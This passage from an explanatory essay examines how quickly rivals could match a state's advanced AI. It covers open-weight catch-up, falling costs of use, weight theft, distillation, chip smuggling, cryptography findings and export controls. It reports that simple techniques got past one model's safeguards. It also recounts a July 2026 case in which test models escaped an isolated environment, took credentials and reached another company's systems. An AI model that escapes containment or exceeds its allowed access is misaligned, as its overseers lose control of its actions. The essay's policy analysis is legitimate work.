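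The restriction gave defenders some time, and they used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Attackers then got GLM-5.3, a model with few limits. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and has a commercial reason to emphasise this danger, but Epoch's experiment also found the model capable of serious attacks. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users to build exploits for six versions of Firefox.

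In August, Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and it could have kept the model restricted for longer. The open-weight gap therefore depends partly on when developers choose to publish. It measures when everyone can get an ability, but a rival government working with its own companies might have it months earlier.

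### The falling cost of use

Once outsiders have an equivalent model, the number of people who can afford to use it grows quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) reports Epoch's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent every three months, or 13-fold a year.

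Epoch's Firefox exploits cost about $1,000 each. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, a similar exploit would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. Epoch's five tests did not include hacking, so the real figures could be quite different.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year when the level is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, the early fall in price would not begin for a secret state model until someone else offered an equivalent.

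These figures cover the cost of using a model, not training it. A person with $6 for the task still needs a model that can do it, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of training the most advanced models grows by two to three and a half times a year. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that closed models are getting cheaper too, which makes open-weight models less of a threat to them. This is less reassuring for a government guarding a dangerous ability than for the companies that sell closed models, since a hacker only needs a model that is good enough for the task.

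People may eventually not need a data centre to run an equivalent AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copied the weights would not have to wait for independent developers to build an equivalent model. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. In a common compressed form that uses half a byte per weight, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

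The owner can make copying the weights over a network very slow by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. This is feasible because users mostly receive text, which takes up little space. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying 1.4 terabytes would take more than five months. Anthropic announced a limit of this kind in 2025. A government that served only its own staff could set a lower limit than a company with millions of customers.

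That does not stop someone who can get to the machines. The owner also has to keep few copies of the weights, limit and vet the people with access, and ideally keep the weights encrypted even while the chips are using them. In 2024, researchers at RAND described five levels of security for model weights, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. They thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach that level. A state project would have that help, although the same agencies have lost some of their own hacking tools.

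*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for managing AI as a national security issue, treats fixing known flaws in a developer's computers as straightforward. Insiders are a harder problem, because strict security makes research less productive and some people leak for ideological reasons.

The best-known leaks and thefts have mostly involved something less valuable than the weights of a leading closed model. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. That year, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum but reportedly did not reach the systems that held OpenAI's models. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and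 data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology firms.

These cases are weak evidence about how secure the best models are. A company might not know that someone had copied its weights, and a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

A model that is good at hacking may be able to break out of an isolated network. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped a supposedly isolated environment, obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test and reject the idea that the models had "gone rogue". Either way, a state isolating such an AI would need a network that could withstand attacks from inside as well as outside.

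### What staff take with them

Researchers who change jobs remember which methods worked and which wasted months, even though they can't memorise the trillions of numbers that make up a model. California law voids most agreements not to join a competitor, and the leading American AI companies regularly hire from one another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

A state could control its staff more tightly than a company can, because people who disclose classified work can go to prison. But it would have to recruit many of its staff from AI companies, and their former colleagues would already know much of what the project started with. It would also have trouble keeping people who could earn far more elsewhere.

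Outsiders can sometimes reproduce a technology knowing little more than that it is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering, but it kept the training method secret. The following January, 130 days later by Raschka's count, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, and described how it was trained. A government could deny rivals this hint by concealing what its AI could do, but it would have to avoid using the AI in ways that revealed its abilities.

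### Chips and remote access

Rivals who know the right methods or have stolen the weights still need chips. The recommended minimum for Kimi K3 is 64 chips, so a thief with that many could run one copy of a model that size, while a state with 100,000 could run more than 1,500. The thief's AI would be of the same quality but could do far less work in total.

Chips are hard to make and come from few suppliers, so Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to the uranium that governments track to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They propose monitoring shipments and adding features that report a chip's location. Some chips get past the present controls. Stewart (2026) describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. By Woodward and Rogoyski's lowest estimate, $3 billion would pay for a cluster of 100,000 chips, though there is no sign that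 one buyer got all the smuggled chips.

Another weakness of the comparison with uranium is that the amount of highly enriched uranium in a bomb has not changed much, while developers keep finding ways to reach the same AI performance with less computing power. A chip shortage therefore delays a rival most in matching the newest model, and less as that model ages.

Large data centres are also difficult to hide, because they need so much electricity and cooling, so governments can more easily watch each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres, to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country a decisive advantage. A state could use the same methods to prolong its lead, at the risk of starting a war.

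If the government offered only remote access, the weights would stay on its own machines, but a rival who collected enough of the model's answers could train another model to imitate it, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

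A government that let only its own staff use its AI would largely close off this route. The nine-month estimate is based on how quickly developers catch up with models they can study, so it may be too short for a model that outsiders never have access to.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI recently made similar discoveries at about the same time and kept the details secret. In a joint statement on December 5, they announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to switch to methods that rely on different mathematics.

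The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). This is good evidence that competing companies can show restraint, at least when publication could harm almost everyone, including themselves.

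It also suggests that such discoveries are hard to monopolise, as GCHQ found when academics matched its work on public-key cryptography. Both companies made their discoveries "in recent months", but The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that they withheld the exact timelines. They have also not said whether they found the same weaknesses. Both use similar methods and deliberately test their models' cryptographic abilities, so a foreign laboratory may have been further behind. Still, the companies did not count on a long lead, and warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs."

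The announcement gave rivals a reason to look for the weaknesses, but silence would have given everyone else less reason to replace the vulnerable methods. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. Their deadline at the end of June is almost seven months after the announcement, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with public closed models in hacking. Defenders probably have longer than that because the companies used unreleased models. But organisations that take several years to switch could still be vulnerable when anyone can download a model able to find the same weaknesses.

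### Where export controls can still work

Export controls cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. American export rules also generally exempt software that its developer has made public. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

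In the summer of 2026, the US government considered banning open-weight models but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). A ban could have stopped American companies from publishing weights, but Z.ai and Moonshot could have kept publishing theirs in China.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. The most promising chokepoints are things nobody can copy from a website. A developer with public weights still needs chips to train a better model or serve millions of users, and chipmakers need specialised machines from a few suppliers. Officials can restrict sales of both the chips and the machines. They could also limit who rents computing power in American data centres, although they may need a new law to treat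 remote use as an export.

The government can also control unpublished weights, if the owner keeps them secure. All these measures work best against large foreign developers and governments. They would do little to stop a small criminal group that had downloaded a model and needed only enough computing power for a few attacks.
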